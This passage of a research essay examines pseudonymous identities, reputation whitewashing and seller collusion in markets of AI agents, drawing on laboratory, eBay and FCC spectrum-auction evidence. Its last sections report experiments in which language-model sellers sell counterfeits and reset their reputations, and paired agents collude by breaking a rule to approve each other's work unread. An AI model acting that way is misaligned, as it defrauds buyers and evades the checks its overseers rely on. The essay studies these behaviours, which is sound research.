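In this design, every agent has a permanent public address, and services that demand accountability keep a record of each call. A service can link all of one agent's calls, and several services can combine their records to follow that agent between them. But they can't see whether two agents belong to the same person. Elm's operator could add a new agent called Fir, and no buyer would know that the two shared an operator. He et al. admit that this weakens bans and reputations. The center can cut off all of a person's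 agents at once, but only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, which seems unlikely over a $10 translation.

The national identity service could perhaps support a better design. It gives each organisation that uses it a different, permanent reference for the same person. If the translation market were one of those organisations, it could use the reference to limit each person to one seller's name. This would be close to Friedman and Resnick's scheme, except that the ministry could match every name to a person, which a blind signature is meant to prevent.

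### What Dogwood would see

A one-per-market pseudonym doesn't hide Cedar from Dogwood, and Cedar can no longer drop the name to escape retaliation. The pseudonym does protect Cedar's operator in other markets. If the same firms also compete in legal translation, for example, Dogwood can't use this log to find Cedar's operator there.

China's design protects the operator less in this respect because an agent's address is the same everywhere, so Dogwood could follow Cedar into legal translation if the two markets pooled their records. But it protects the operator more in another respect, because Cedar's operator can link Gorse as a separate agent and rivals can't connect the two. The State Information Center can connect them. That ability might help a competition authority find out whether Alder and Birch were really competitors, though the paper doesn't say whether an authority could ask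 for this information.

Anonymous credentials have a much larger effect, because every sale happens under a new name. Dogwood can't tell which seller cut its price, and may not know that the same seller got both $8 jobs. The proof of good standing gives buyers a defence against Elm that they would lack with new names alone.

A determined cartel may still be able to find out that Cedar made the two $8 sales. An honest seller gets past a blacklist by proving that the tickets on it aren't its own. If the cartel can see the tickets from the $8 sales, it can ask each member for the same proof about those tickets, and every member except Cedar can provide it. Tsang and colleagues list the ability to prove or disprove ownership of a ticket as a useful feature, which it is for a website. A market could hide the tickets to prevent collusion, but it would then have to stop sellers from reading the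 blacklist, which they need for their proofs. The cartel would have to communicate to demand these proofs, though, and that might give an antitrust authority evidence of an agreement.

Buyers also lose information. With a persistent pseudonym, a buyer can see that Cedar is good at engine manuals and slow in December, and can discount a rating that looks fake. An anonymous credential shows the buyer only the summary that the market's rules allow, such as "at least 32 good ratings and no unresolved complaints". The buyer also can't follow chains of past service to resist fake ratings, as buyers could in the simulation by Feldman, Lai and colleagues. Unlinkable records would also make it harder for outsiders to spot a cartel by studying each seller's price history.

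AnonRep leaves the length of a round open, which suggests a compromise. If names lasted a week, buyers could inspect a week of detailed history and rely on a score for everything earlier. Dogwood could identify and punish a price cut only if it acted before the week ended. Agents that trade every few minutes would have plenty of time to do that, so their market would probably need much shorter rounds.

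### Who counts as one operator

All of these designs rely on someone to stop an operator from collecting several credentials. Friedman and Resnick point out that the intermediary issuing certificates must either be a monopolist or share information with its competitors about who already has one. They suggest auctioning the job under a contract that sets a fixed fee, a maximum waiting time and regular audits. In a market with few sellers, barring the sellers from the auction would also be wise, because the winner could refuse certificates to new competitors.

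The issuer might be able to rely on identity checks that governments have already done. *Zero-knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, a dissertation from the University of Maryland, includes a way to build anonymous credentials from existing government documents. But proof that each credential holder is a unique person doesn't establish how many separate operators there are. A firm with 200 employees could collect 200 personal credentials. If the issuer counts companies instead, the parent of Alder and Birch can get one credential for each subsidiary. To treat them as one operator, the issuer would have to investigate who owns each company.

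Counting agents would be even less useful. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that anyone with a copy of a model can run many instances of it, and that nobody can enforce a limit of one without tying the identity to particular hardware. It makes more sense to let an operator run as many agents as it likes under one name. The Chinese system does this on a small scale by letting agents share the key of the parent agent that created them. Outsiders can't tell which of these agents acted, but a buyer has little need to know as long as bad work damages the shared name's reputation. A careless agent's mistakes then also hurt the careful agents that share its name, which gives the operator a reason to supervise them all.

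People can also rent out their credentials. He and colleagues say that every real-name registration system has produced a black market in verified accounts, and they expect theirs to do the same. A trace will lead the authorities to the person who passed the face scan, who may be poor or may not understand what the agents are doing.

One-per-market pseudonyms still have some value when there is a black market in them, because the rent works like an entry fee. In the translation market, a rent of about $5.56 would deter whitewashing as well as an entry fee of that size, but honest sellers would pay nothing. Friedman and Resnick note more generally that checking true identities places almost no burden on someone who wants one name and a large one on someone who wants several.

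If the borrower uses the lender's secret number, a ban applies to the lender too, so what people charge to rent out their names would depend partly on how much a ban would hurt them. A person who never plans to sell translations loses nothing from a ban on selling them, and might rent out the name for very little. A ban on every kind of online work would be more serious. This is an argument for wider markets, but it has to be weighed against the privacy that operators lose in them.

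Someone who steals an identity pays no rent for it. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. A thief who copies a shared key could ruin the reputation of everything that depends on it. Market participants then have to decide whether to believe an operator that blames a thief for its bad ratings, as Elm's operator would.

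### Recognition from prices, timing and style

Cryptography can hide a seller's name, but the seller still has to quote a price and deliver the work, and this activity can reveal private information. Research by Minkus and others, cited by Zhai and colleagues, exposed eBay users' sensitive purchases by analysing the transactions and feedback attached to their pseudonyms. In an example from He and colleagues, an agent books appointments for one household, and its activities reveal whom it works for, whatever credential it uses.

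Zhai and colleagues leave writing style out of their design because they consider it unreliable to identify authors from short messages. But translators deliver whole manuals, so Dogwood could commission one through a buying agent, compare its terminology and formatting with earlier work, and perhaps recognise the seller. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring an agent's behaviour to confirm its identity, so that an operator can't secretly replace a good model with a bad one. Similar measurements might help a rival recognise an agent that has changed its name. But if two sellers use the same model, their work may be hard to tell apart.

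Dogwood has only four rivals in this market, so it could single one out with two yes-or-no clues that each halve the remaining candidates, such as whether the seller replies within a second and whether it writes "click" or "press". Dogwood also doesn't have to be right every time. By the earlier calculation, Cedar's price cut stops being profitable once rivals have about a 22% chance of identifying and punishing it, and a random guess among four rivals is right 25% of the time. But if Dogwood guessed, it would attack an innocent seller three times out of four, and those sellers might fight back. Even weak clues would make those mistakes less common.

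A crowd of thousands would be much safer, but a credential can only hide a seller among the competitors that exist. This is a problem for Cedar because collusion is easiest when there are few sellers, as the threshold of 1 − 1/n shows.

A market can remove some of the clues by sending quotes only to the buyer who asked for them, delivering finished work at fixed times, and requiring a standard file format. Dogwood could still buy translations and study them, but it would have to pay for each one and start matching names again after the next round.

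## Evidence from people: laboratory markets and spectrum auctions

In Friedman and Resnick's model, established players treat newcomers just badly enough to make cheating unprofitable. Real buyers have to guess how badly that is. In *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, Wibral (2014) tested how well they guess by having students at the University of Bonn play for real money.

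### Sellers who could erase their ratings

Each session had six buyers and six sellers and lasted 20 rounds. A computer paired buyers with sellers at random, but never matched the same two in consecutive rounds. Each began the round with 10 tokens. The buyer could send some or all of these to the seller, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The seller then chose how much to send back. A buyer who sent all 10 finished with 15 if the seller split the resulting 30 evenly, and with nothing if the seller kept everything. Where there was a rating system, the buyer then rated the seller good, neutral or bad, and later buyers saw the seller's totals before they sent anything.

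Wibral ran three versions, with 96 people in each. In one, ratings were permanent. In another, sellers could erase their ratings for free at the start of any round and appear as a "new player". The third had no ratings. Half the participants in each session joined late, in rounds 4, 8 or 13, so buyers couldn't tell whether a "new player" had just joined or had erased their ratings.

| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
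|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return on what they sent | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Buyers' average payoff per round | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Sellers' average payoff per round | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

Sellers earned as much with erasable ratings as with permanent ones, so buyers bore the whole loss from whitewashing. Some buyers stopped taking part, and the share of rounds in which a buyer sent nothing rose from 8% to 15%. The evidence is only moderately strong because each version had just eight sessions. In a comparison of session averages, a gap this large would arise by chance 9% of the time for amounts sent and 6% of the time for returns. Regressions on individual decisions give clearer results. It is less certain that erasable ratings are better than none, although the returns suggest they are.

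Sellers used the eraser much as theory suggests. On average, they wiped their ratings in 28% of the rounds in which they could. Most did so when they had exactly one more bad rating than good, and 86% of sellers in that position took a new identity. They had good reason to, since buyers sent an average of 3.29 to a seller with that record and 4.88 to a new player.

In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, that gap would have closed, because buyers would have trusted a new player no more than the worst known cheat. The students who played as buyers trusted new players too much. Buyers would have done best to send new players nothing, because after the first round nine out of ten "new" players were sellers who had erased their ratings. These sellers sent back 10% less than buyers had sent them, while genuine newcomers sent back 40% more.

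With permanent ratings, buyers sent new players 7.38 on average, so a genuine newcomer lost about a third of its business when ratings could be erased. But this penalty for starting over was too small to stop the cheats. With erasable ratings, sellers who collected more bad ratings than good earned 20.74 a round, compared with 18.39 for sellers with more good than bad. With permanent ratings, the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly.

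Some sellers also seem to have built a reputation in order to exploit it. Buyers at first profited from identities that lasted several rounds, but in each identity's final round they lost about as much as they did to identities that lasted only one round. Gatta and colleagues' model of a seller who exploits its reputation describes the same pattern.

Wibral repeated the comparison with a simpler game, in which the buyer chose whether to buy and the seller chose whether to ship. When histories were permanent, buyers bought from 96% of new sellers, and sellers shipped 88% of orders. When sellers could erase their histories, these shares fell to 52% and 69%. A buyer kept 35 by not buying, and got 50 if the goods came and 0 if they didn't, so buyers broke even when sellers shipped 70% of orders. With erasable histories, buyers as a group therefore did about as well as if they had not bought at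 all.

Two features of the experiment make it hard to compare with a real market. Buyers had to deal with whichever seller the computer gave them, whereas Elm's customers in the translation market could have gone to Alder. Being able to switch would probably put more pressure on sellers to behave. On the other hand, many of the students were honest even when they had nothing to gain, and firms that run selling agents may be less so. In the last round, when a reputation was worth nothing, 11 of the 34 sellers who received money still gave the buyer a profit of at least 50%.

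### What an established name earned on eBay

Buyers in a real market can offer a newcomer a lower price instead of sending fewer tokens. Many researchers have tried to measure this discount by comparing eBay sellers with different ratings, but experienced sellers also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one seller trade under eight names.

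The seller was John Swanson, a co-author and postcard dealer whose eBay score was above 2,000. Swanson opened seven new accounts and paired similar lots, such as two batches of old Valentine cards. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one. The two appeared in different weeks, and each account had its own page design so that customers wouldn't notice the experiment.

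In 198 pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, with an error range of about zero to 19%. Loyalty from old customers may explain part of this, since they made up 24% of the bidding on the established name's lots and 11% on the others.

An 8% price gap could deter whitewashing if it lasts for enough sales. In the translation market, a translator with a new name would charge about $9.25 where an established one charged $10. Losing 75 cents once would not deter anyone from cheating to gain $5. But the discount on eBay lasted beyond the first sale. The new accounts collected up to 17 good ratings during the experiment, and Resnick and colleagues found no sign that this narrowed the gap. If a tenth of translators leave after each round, a 75-cent discount that lasts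 for 13 jobs costs a returning cheat about $5 on average, which would be enough to deter an established translator.

Lower pay for new sellers would not deter a newcomer from cheating. A seller that cheats on its first job and registers again would have earned less on its next 12 jobs anyway. Starting over adds only one more discounted job after those 12, and the seller may have left by then, so the expected cost is about 19 cents. To deter cheating from the first job on, a market has to concentrate the dues at the start, as in Friedman and Resnick's scheme.

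Resnick and colleagues also tested how a few bad ratings affect a new seller. They bought lots from three of their own new accounts, left one or two complaints on each, and then listed another 35 matched pairs of lots. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the accounts without them sold 16, and the complaints had no apparent effect on prices either. The sample was small, but the researchers also suspected that most buyers probably didn't see the complaints, because the listing page showed only the number of good ratings minus the number of bad ones, and buyers had to click through for details. They cite work by Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of bad ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying a percentage in 2003.

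Sellers could therefore go unpunished even in a market with permanent names and accurate ratings, because buyers had to click to see the bad ratings and could skip that step. A buying agent can read the whole log with little effort, but someone has to program or instruct it to do so.

### When sellers can see one another's results

Sellers in these two experiments had nothing to gain from watching each other. Economists have studied collusion among sellers separately, usually in laboratory markets where a formula replaces the buyers.

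Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, pooled 18 studies of such markets, with 1,339 participants in groups of at least three. The same people met in every round and could not communicate. Fiala and Suetens gave each market a collusion score, which is 1 if the sellers made the largest possible joint profit, 0 if they behaved as self-interested sellers would in a single round, and negative if they competed more fiercely than that.

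The average score was −0.53 where sellers saw how much each rival had earned and 0.00 where they didn't. After accounting for other differences between the experiments, Fiala and Suetens estimated that seeing rivals' profits lowered the score by between 0.4 and 0.8.

This looks like the opposite of what Stigler's account of cartel monitoring predicts. Fiala and Suetens offer several explanations but can't tell from their data which is right. Seeing what others earn may make people think more about their own profits, or make them less willing to cooperate when profits are unequal. People may also copy whoever earned the most. To see how copying could have this effect, suppose three firms each choose how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus their total output.

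| Output of the three firms | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 1,200, 1,200, 1,200 |
| 20, 20, 30 | 50 | 1,000, 1,000, 1,500 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 900, 900, 900 |
| 30, 30, 40 | 20 | 600, 600, 800 |
| 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first firm to expand from 20 to 30 earns more than the others, so they copy it, and all three end up earning 900. A firm that cared only about its own profit would stop there, because going to 40 reduces its profit to 800. But its rivals make only 600 in that round, and if they copy the leader again, the price falls to zero.

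Players cannot copy one another in the first round because they have not yet seen anything to copy. Consistent with this, Fiala and Suetens found no significant effect in that round, although their estimate for markets was too imprecise to rule one out. The pattern was clearer in 71 studies of public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. Contributions fell by about 12 percentage points when players saw one another's earnings.

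Seeing rivals' choices, rather than their earnings, seems to have helped cooperation. It raised contributions to the common fund by about 6 points and, in most of the regressions, raised the collusion score by about 0.5. The second figure is uncertain because experiments that showed each seller's choices usually showed each seller's profits too, which makes the effects hard to separate. Showing total output also appeared to increase collusion, but this result disappeared when Fiala and Suetens left out the studies designed to test it.

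A log of completed sales would often show both. Anyone who knows that a translation costs $5 to produce can work out from the table of five sellers that Cedar made $6 in round 2 while Alder made $5. If the others copied Cedar, everyone would charge $8 and make $3.

*Firm-specific information and explicit collusion in experimental oligopolies* (Gomez-Martinez, Onderstal and Sonnemans, 2016) reports an experiment in which firms chose how much to produce, as in the example above. The experiment varied both what firms saw and whether they could communicate. Without communication, data on individual firms made the markets very competitive, as in the earlier studies. With communication, the same data made the markets less competitive and cartels more stable. Firms also gained more from talking when they had individual data, so they had a stronger incentive to form a cartel.

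The example suggests why. Suppose that the three firms have agreed to produce 20 each, and one produces 30. If they see only the total of 70, each honest firm knows that the other two produced 50 between them, but not which one broke the agreement, and the cheat can pretend not to know either. Individual figures identify the cheat, and firms that can talk can then confront it instead of all giving up on the agreement. Firms with no agreement have nothing to enforce, so the figures mainly show them that producing more is more profitable.

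The formulas for how patient colluding sellers must be don't account for any of these effects. Gómez Martinez (2016), in *Essays in experimental industrial organization*, points out that the standard model of collusion makes the same predictions whether or not firms can communicate. On this evidence, a market designer who publishes each seller's results is relying on the sellers not to communicate. Agents built on language models can exchange messages easily, and a log with free-text comments would give them a place to do it.

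The choice between disclosing individual firms' data and disclosing only totals may matter less when sellers decide for themselves what to reveal. Kopányi and Kopányi-Peuker (2015), in *Endogenous information disclosure in experimental oligopolies*, found that participants shared information to signal that they wanted to collude, and produced significantly less when they shared than when they chose not to. Individual data led to more attempts at collusion than totals did, but market outcomes were not significantly different. When participants chose not to share, output was higher than in markets where sharing was impossible.

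### Bids that carried messages

Firms in these quantity-setting markets, like those in Green and Porter's model, can't punish one rival alone, but bidders in some radio licence auctions can. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned licences since 1994, typically hundreds at a time. Each licence covers a particular area, and each phone company cares about some areas more than others. Bidding proceeds in rounds and stays open on every licence until nobody makes a new bid on any of them. A company that is outbid in one area can therefore retaliate by bidding in an area that matters to the company that outbid it.

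*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes how bidders used their bids to signal to rivals. In the early auctions, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name after each round, and bidders could type in any amount. Cramton and Schwartz documented how some bidders put messages in the last three digits. For instance, a company that wanted a rival to stay out of market 451 could bid $1,000,451 for a licence the rival wanted. In one dispute, a bidder called High Plains asked the FCC to disqualify another, Mercury, for bidding in this way.

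The FCC then replaced typed amounts with a short menu of permitted bids, which made number codes impossible, but bidders could still retaliate. In AWS-1, a 2006 auction of licences for advanced wireless services, T-Mobile had held the top bid on Hawaii since round 55, and a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, had held the top bid on Columbia, Missouri, since round 62. Cavalier then bid on Hawaii. In round 117 T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid on Columbia, which it had never done before. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again, and T-Mobile made no further bids on Columbia.

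One bid was enough to send the message because both companies could see who had made it. Dogwood did much the same to Cedar by undercutting it with Cedar's own buyers. A persistent pseudonym would have worked just as well for T-Mobile if Cavalier had used the same one in Hawaii and Missouri.

### Hiding the bidders

The FCC had considered concealing bidders' names in AWS-1. One of its commissioners, Deborah Taylor Tate, said leading scholars had warned that the existing rules allowed tacit collusion and might even invite it. The FCC decided to keep the names public if there was enough competition. Each bidder has a limit on how many licences it may pursue at once, weighted by size, and the test was whether these limits added up to at least three times the licences on offer. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public.

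Two years later, the FCC did conceal bidders' names in an auction of 700 MHz licences. After each round it published only the highest bid on each licence. Bidders learned the names, the losing bids and one another's remaining limits after the auction.

Bajari and Yeo compared these two auctions with two earlier ones. They counted "jump bids", which they defined as bids more than 5% above the required minimum, because bidders can use them to signal or intimidate. For the two later auctions, they also counted episodes of apparent retaliation.

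| | C block (1995–96) | Auction 35 (2000–01) | AWS-1 (2006) | 700 MHz (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders' names during the auction | Public | Public | Public | Hidden |
| Permitted bids per licence in a round | Any amount above the minimum | 9 | 9 | 1 or 3 |
| Number of bids | 27,763 | 19,798 | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Jump bids | 4.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Retaliation, loosest definition | – | – | 317 | 275 |
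| Retaliation, strictest definition | – | – | 38 | 17 |

Most of the fall in jump bids came when menus of bid amounts were introduced, while bidders' names were still public. The final drop in 2008 is weak evidence about anonymity, because a bidder whose menu has only one amount cannot jump.

Retaliation is the better test. A bid counted as retaliation only if it came within two rounds after a rival displaced the bidder elsewhere, and was on a licence in which the rival had clearly shown interest and the bidder had shown none. The stricter definitions also required that only one rival and one licence fit this description. They excluded cases in which the bidder gave up while the rival carried on, or in which the bidder later bid on the licence for possibly ordinary reasons.

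Under the strictest definition, there were 17 episodes in the anonymous auction and 38 in AWS-1, even though the anonymous auction had more than twice as many bids. Bidders in the anonymous auction couldn't see who had displaced them, so some of the 17 must be lucky guesses or coincidences that look like retaliation. If all 17 were coincidences, and coincidences increase in proportion to the number of bids, about eight of the 38 episodes in AWS-1 would be coincidences too. Public names might explain the other 30 or so.

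Bajari and Yeo also checked whether bidders simply bid on the licences that offered them the best value at current prices. Suppose a company bids on Denver in one round and on Seattle in the next, although Seattle's price has risen by more. If its valuations haven't changed, the company isn't simply seeking the best value, and it may be sending a signal or hiding its intentions. Such switches appeared in almost every round of the C block auction before round 93, but were absent from most rounds of the 700 MHz auction after round 33.

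Anonymity may not explain all of this, because the FCC had changed several other rules. The C block auction had no minimum opening bids, so companies could cheaply bid on licences they didn't want. In AWS-1 the opening minimums added up to 8% of the final prices, and in the 700 MHz auction to 10%. The FCC had also limited how often bidders could withdraw bids, and in 2008 it allowed bids on packages of licences for the first time among these four auctions. The bidders differed too, since the C block was reserved for smaller companies, whereas Verizon and AT&T dominated in 2008. Bajari and Yeo accept that any of these differences could have affected bidding. They add that companies may have found less obvious ways to collude, or may never have colluded.

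Prices don't settle the question. After adjusting for population and the amount of spectrum, bidders paid more than twice as much in the 700 MHz auction as in AWS-1, but 700 MHz signals travel farther and pass through walls more easily, so those licences were worth more. The highest prices of the four auctions came in Auction 35, where everyone could see the bidders' names.

Some carriers objected to anonymous bidding. MetroPCS argued that it would hurt small companies because they used the bids of well-known rivals to convince lenders that a licence was worth the price. Cramton, who had helped document the coded bids, wrote to the FCC on behalf of AT&T that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. Alltel wanted the FCC to at least publish changes in each bidder's limit after every round. Verizon, Google and a coalition of public-interest groups supported the FCC.

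MetroPCS had a reasonable argument about uncertain values, because a company that knows an experienced rival wants a licence has a reason to think the licence is valuable. Translators have less need of such hints, because each knows what a job costs. The FCC knew every bidder from the start and could hold the winners to their bids, so it lost nothing by keeping bidders' names from one another for a few months. A buyer choosing a translator, however, needs to know while the market is still running which seller sent someone gibberish.

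### The combination nobody varied

Each of these studies covers either collusion or cheating under changeable identities, but not both. Wibral's sellers could change identities, but they didn't compete for buyers, so they had no price to fix. Sellers in the pooled market experiments could collude, but they had no human buyers to cheat. Companies in the spectrum auctions could sometimes see what their rivals did, but they couldn't return under a new name after a bad round.

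The market experiments also don't show how much lasting names contribute to collusion. Fiala and Suetens recorded whether players saw each rival's choice, but not whether they could link it to that rival's earlier choices. If an experiment listed individual outputs in a new random order each round, players would see that someone had cheated but could not recognise the cheat later. Comparing this with a list that kept a fixed label for each firm would isolate the effect of identifying rivals, which the four spectrum auctions could not do.

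An experiment on both fraud and collusion would need sellers who set prices and could also take a buyer's money and deliver nothing. Some groups would have permanent names and others replaceable ones. Under each naming rule, some sellers would see their rivals' individual sales and others only the totals, and some would be able to talk to each other. Replaceable names should lead to more fraud, as they did in Bonn. They might also lower prices, because a cartel member could undercut the others under a second name, as Cedar's operator might with Gorse. The experimenter would have to measure buyers' combined losses from fraud and overcharging, since a group with low prices might still be the worst one to buy from.

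## Experiments with language-model agents

When students in Bonn could erase their ratings for free, most who had one more bad rating than good ones erased them. Sellers run by language models might behave differently. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for whitewashing in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online shop where GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, plays every buyer and seller.

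### Would agents drop a bad name?

Each run has ten sellers and ten buyers and lasts ten rounds. A seller can make good products for $4 each or poor ones for $2, and can advertise either kind as good. The platform fixes the price at $8 for anything advertised as good and $3 for anything advertised as poor. A seller therefore makes a profit of $4 on a good product advertised as good, $1 on a poor product advertised as poor, and $6 on a poor product advertised as good. Buyers learn the true quality after paying and then give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

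The researchers also interviewed each seller in every round and kept the interviews out of the seller's memory. In one question, they told the seller that it had many bad reviews because of past fraud, that these made it very hard to attract buyers, and that it could clear them by resetting its identity. On average, sellers favoured a reset in 63.4% of their answers.

This figure measures only what GPT-4o said it would do in a situation the researchers described. They asked every seller the question in every round, including the first, when nobody had any reviews. They also explained the benefits of a reset, so it is a little surprising that GPT-4o said it would keep the damaged name in more than a third of its answers.

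From a certain round onward, sellers had a command that refreshed their reputation. According to the paper's appendix, they used it 10.6 times per run on average, or about once per seller. The command had no stated price, but the instructions limited sellers to one action per round, so a reset may have cost a seller that round's sales. That would make it expensive for an honest seller, who could earn $16 in a round by making four good products.

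A clean record also earned a seller nothing extra in this market, because the buyers had enough money for everything on offer and every product sold at its fixed price. The sellers didn't know this, because their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o will sometimes use a reset command if it has one, but not how often an agent would whitewash when a clean name brings in money.

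### A deposit on each claim

In a second version of the market, a seller could put $8 in escrow to back its claim that a product was good. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. The platform knew the true quality of every product, so it judged every challenge correctly. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, the seller expects to make 6 − 8p dollars from it, which is less than the $4 it would make honestly once p exceeds one quarter.

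Counterfeits (poor products sold as good) fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and from 13% of sales to 3%. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

The reason is less clear. Escrow was optional, and products without it sold just as well, so a seller could offer counterfeits without escrow and avoid risking a deposit. Some sellers apparently did this, since the 14 counterfeits earned $84, the full $6 each, and no seller seems to have lost a deposit. Lei and colleagues accept that a rational seller would have kept selling counterfeits without escrow. GPT-4o cheated less anyway, but a more calculating model might not, unless buyers refused goods without escrow.

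The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each version had only five runs and the amount of cheating varied widely. In the runs that supplied the interview answers, sellers listed 131.6 counterfeits on average, nearly three times as many as in the comparison with escrow, under what appear to be the same rules. In another set of runs, the researchers let sellers exchange messages and posted bad news in their channel:

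| News posted to sellers | Counterfeits per run, ratings only | Counterfeits per run, ratings and escrow |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no channel | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| An urgent loan payment | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Sellers with a channel and no escrow cheated less than sellers with escrow and no channel, so it is hard to treat the fall from 45.8 to 14.0 as a general measure of the effect of deposits.

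The deposit secured a claim about a product, and the seller lost nothing by resetting its identity. The deposit therefore differs from an identity bond, and the experiment doesn't test the stake threshold that Gatta and colleagues calculated. Lei and colleagues report the number of resets only for the market without escrow, so we can't tell whether deposits made sellers keep their names longer.

A deposit on each sale could still make whitewashing matter less, because a large enough deposit removes the gain from cheating under any name. The deposit also works without lasting names, so rivals would learn less about each other. But the simulated platform never misjudged a product, and no judge of translations could be that accurate.

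### Treating strangers better than friends

Newcomer dues deter cheating only if established agents treat a stranger worse than a partner with a good record. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in tests of six language models on four games. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

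The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. If they differ, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2.

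When the models played a game only once, nearly all of them defected. The exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time outside the public-goods game. Newer models might therefore cheat more than GPT-4o did in TruthMarketTwin.

Tewolde and colleagues then showed each player, before every round, a record of its own last three rounds and those of its new partner. Players knew each other by persistent pseudonyms such as "Agent #10". After every round there was an 80% chance of another. The table gives average points per round, with each model's own results in the lower half.

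| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone cooperates | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |
| All models, single game | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 |
| All models, same partner every round | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 |
| All models, new partners with records | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with records | 1.54 | 1.10 | 2.04 | 8.47 |
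| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning), with records | 1.32 | 1.01 | 2.37 | 8.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (no reasoning), with records | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.97 | 7.99 |
| GPT-5.2, with records | 1.41 | 1.05 | 2.32 | 8.13 |
| GPT-4o, with records | 1.58 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 7.60 |
| Qwen3-30B, with records | 1.48 | 1.22 | 2.20 | 7.69 |

Records closed about two thirds of the gap between universal defection and universal cooperation in the trust game, 41% in the prisoner's dilemma, 17% in the public-goods game and 4% in the traveller's dilemma. A model's own score doesn't measure how cooperative it was, because a model can also score well by exploiting others.

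In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always gains 1 point by defecting, and a partner's cooperation is always worth 2 points. Let g be the probability that partners cooperate with a well-behaved player, and n the probability that they cooperate with a stranger. A player who defects and then changes its name gains 1 point now and expects to lose 0.8 × 2 × (g − n) in the next round. Looking one round ahead, defecting stops producing a net gain only if g exceeds n by at least 0.625. In the experiment, n was higher than g, so the player would have gained from both the defection and the new name.

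A defector that kept its old name would have fared much worse than one that took a new name, because the models defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. Among models like these, a cheat would have a strong reason to whitewash, and even an honest agent might be tempted to discard a good record.

However, players lacked a history only in the first round, when everyone was new. By the time anyone had a good record, some players had already been cheated and may have grown suspicious of everyone. The result might therefore reflect a general decline in trust, and it doesn't show how established agents would treat a single newcomer. The researchers could test this by giving one player a blank record in the middle of a game and comparing how others treat that player with how they treat a cooperative veteran.

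In the first round of the public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions defected 50–100% of the time.

Other results suggest that the models' reasoning took little account of the value of a good reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average score with records fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although a longer expected game should make a reputation more valuable. GPT-5.2, which the researchers used to classify the models' written reasoning, found no mention of reciprocity in the games with records. It found uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of cases.

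Tewolde and colleagues also tested a more detailed version of the records, which showed what a partner's earlier partners had done. A player can use this information to distinguish an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment, which isn't possible with the simple marks in Feldman and Chuang's evolutionary model. Yet across the four games, the detailed version closed only 23% of the gap to full cooperation, compared with 32% for the simpler one. Publishing only a short summary of each seller's standing would reveal less to rivals, and these results suggest it might not leave buyers much worse off.

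Contracts that rewarded or fined players for particular actions worked much better than either kind of record, closing 80% of the gap. Players proposed the contracts and voted on them, and each player could refuse the winning one. Like the escrow in TruthMarketTwin, the contracts depended on someone being able to verify what each player had done, but players didn't need to know about one another's past.

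### When a colluding partner leaves

Many older pricing algorithms use Q-learning, learning by trial and error which price earns the most after each recent combination of prices. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn showing that such algorithms stop colluding when they face a new rival, because each has adapted to the one it trained with. Cahyono tested whether agents built on language models also stop colluding when they face a new rival.

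Two agents, Alice and Bob, each checked a short program for bugs and then decided whether to accept the other's verdict. The rules allowed them to accept only after reading the other's complete work log. But the logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and each message could hold only 200, so an agent that followed the rules always had to reject. Agents earned 10 points for correctly judging whether the other's work was right, so accepting usually earned them points. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once they had broken the rule together twice.

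Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models. Cahyono then wiped one agent's memory in each pair, in effect replacing that agent with a newcomer, and continued the task for up to five more episodes.

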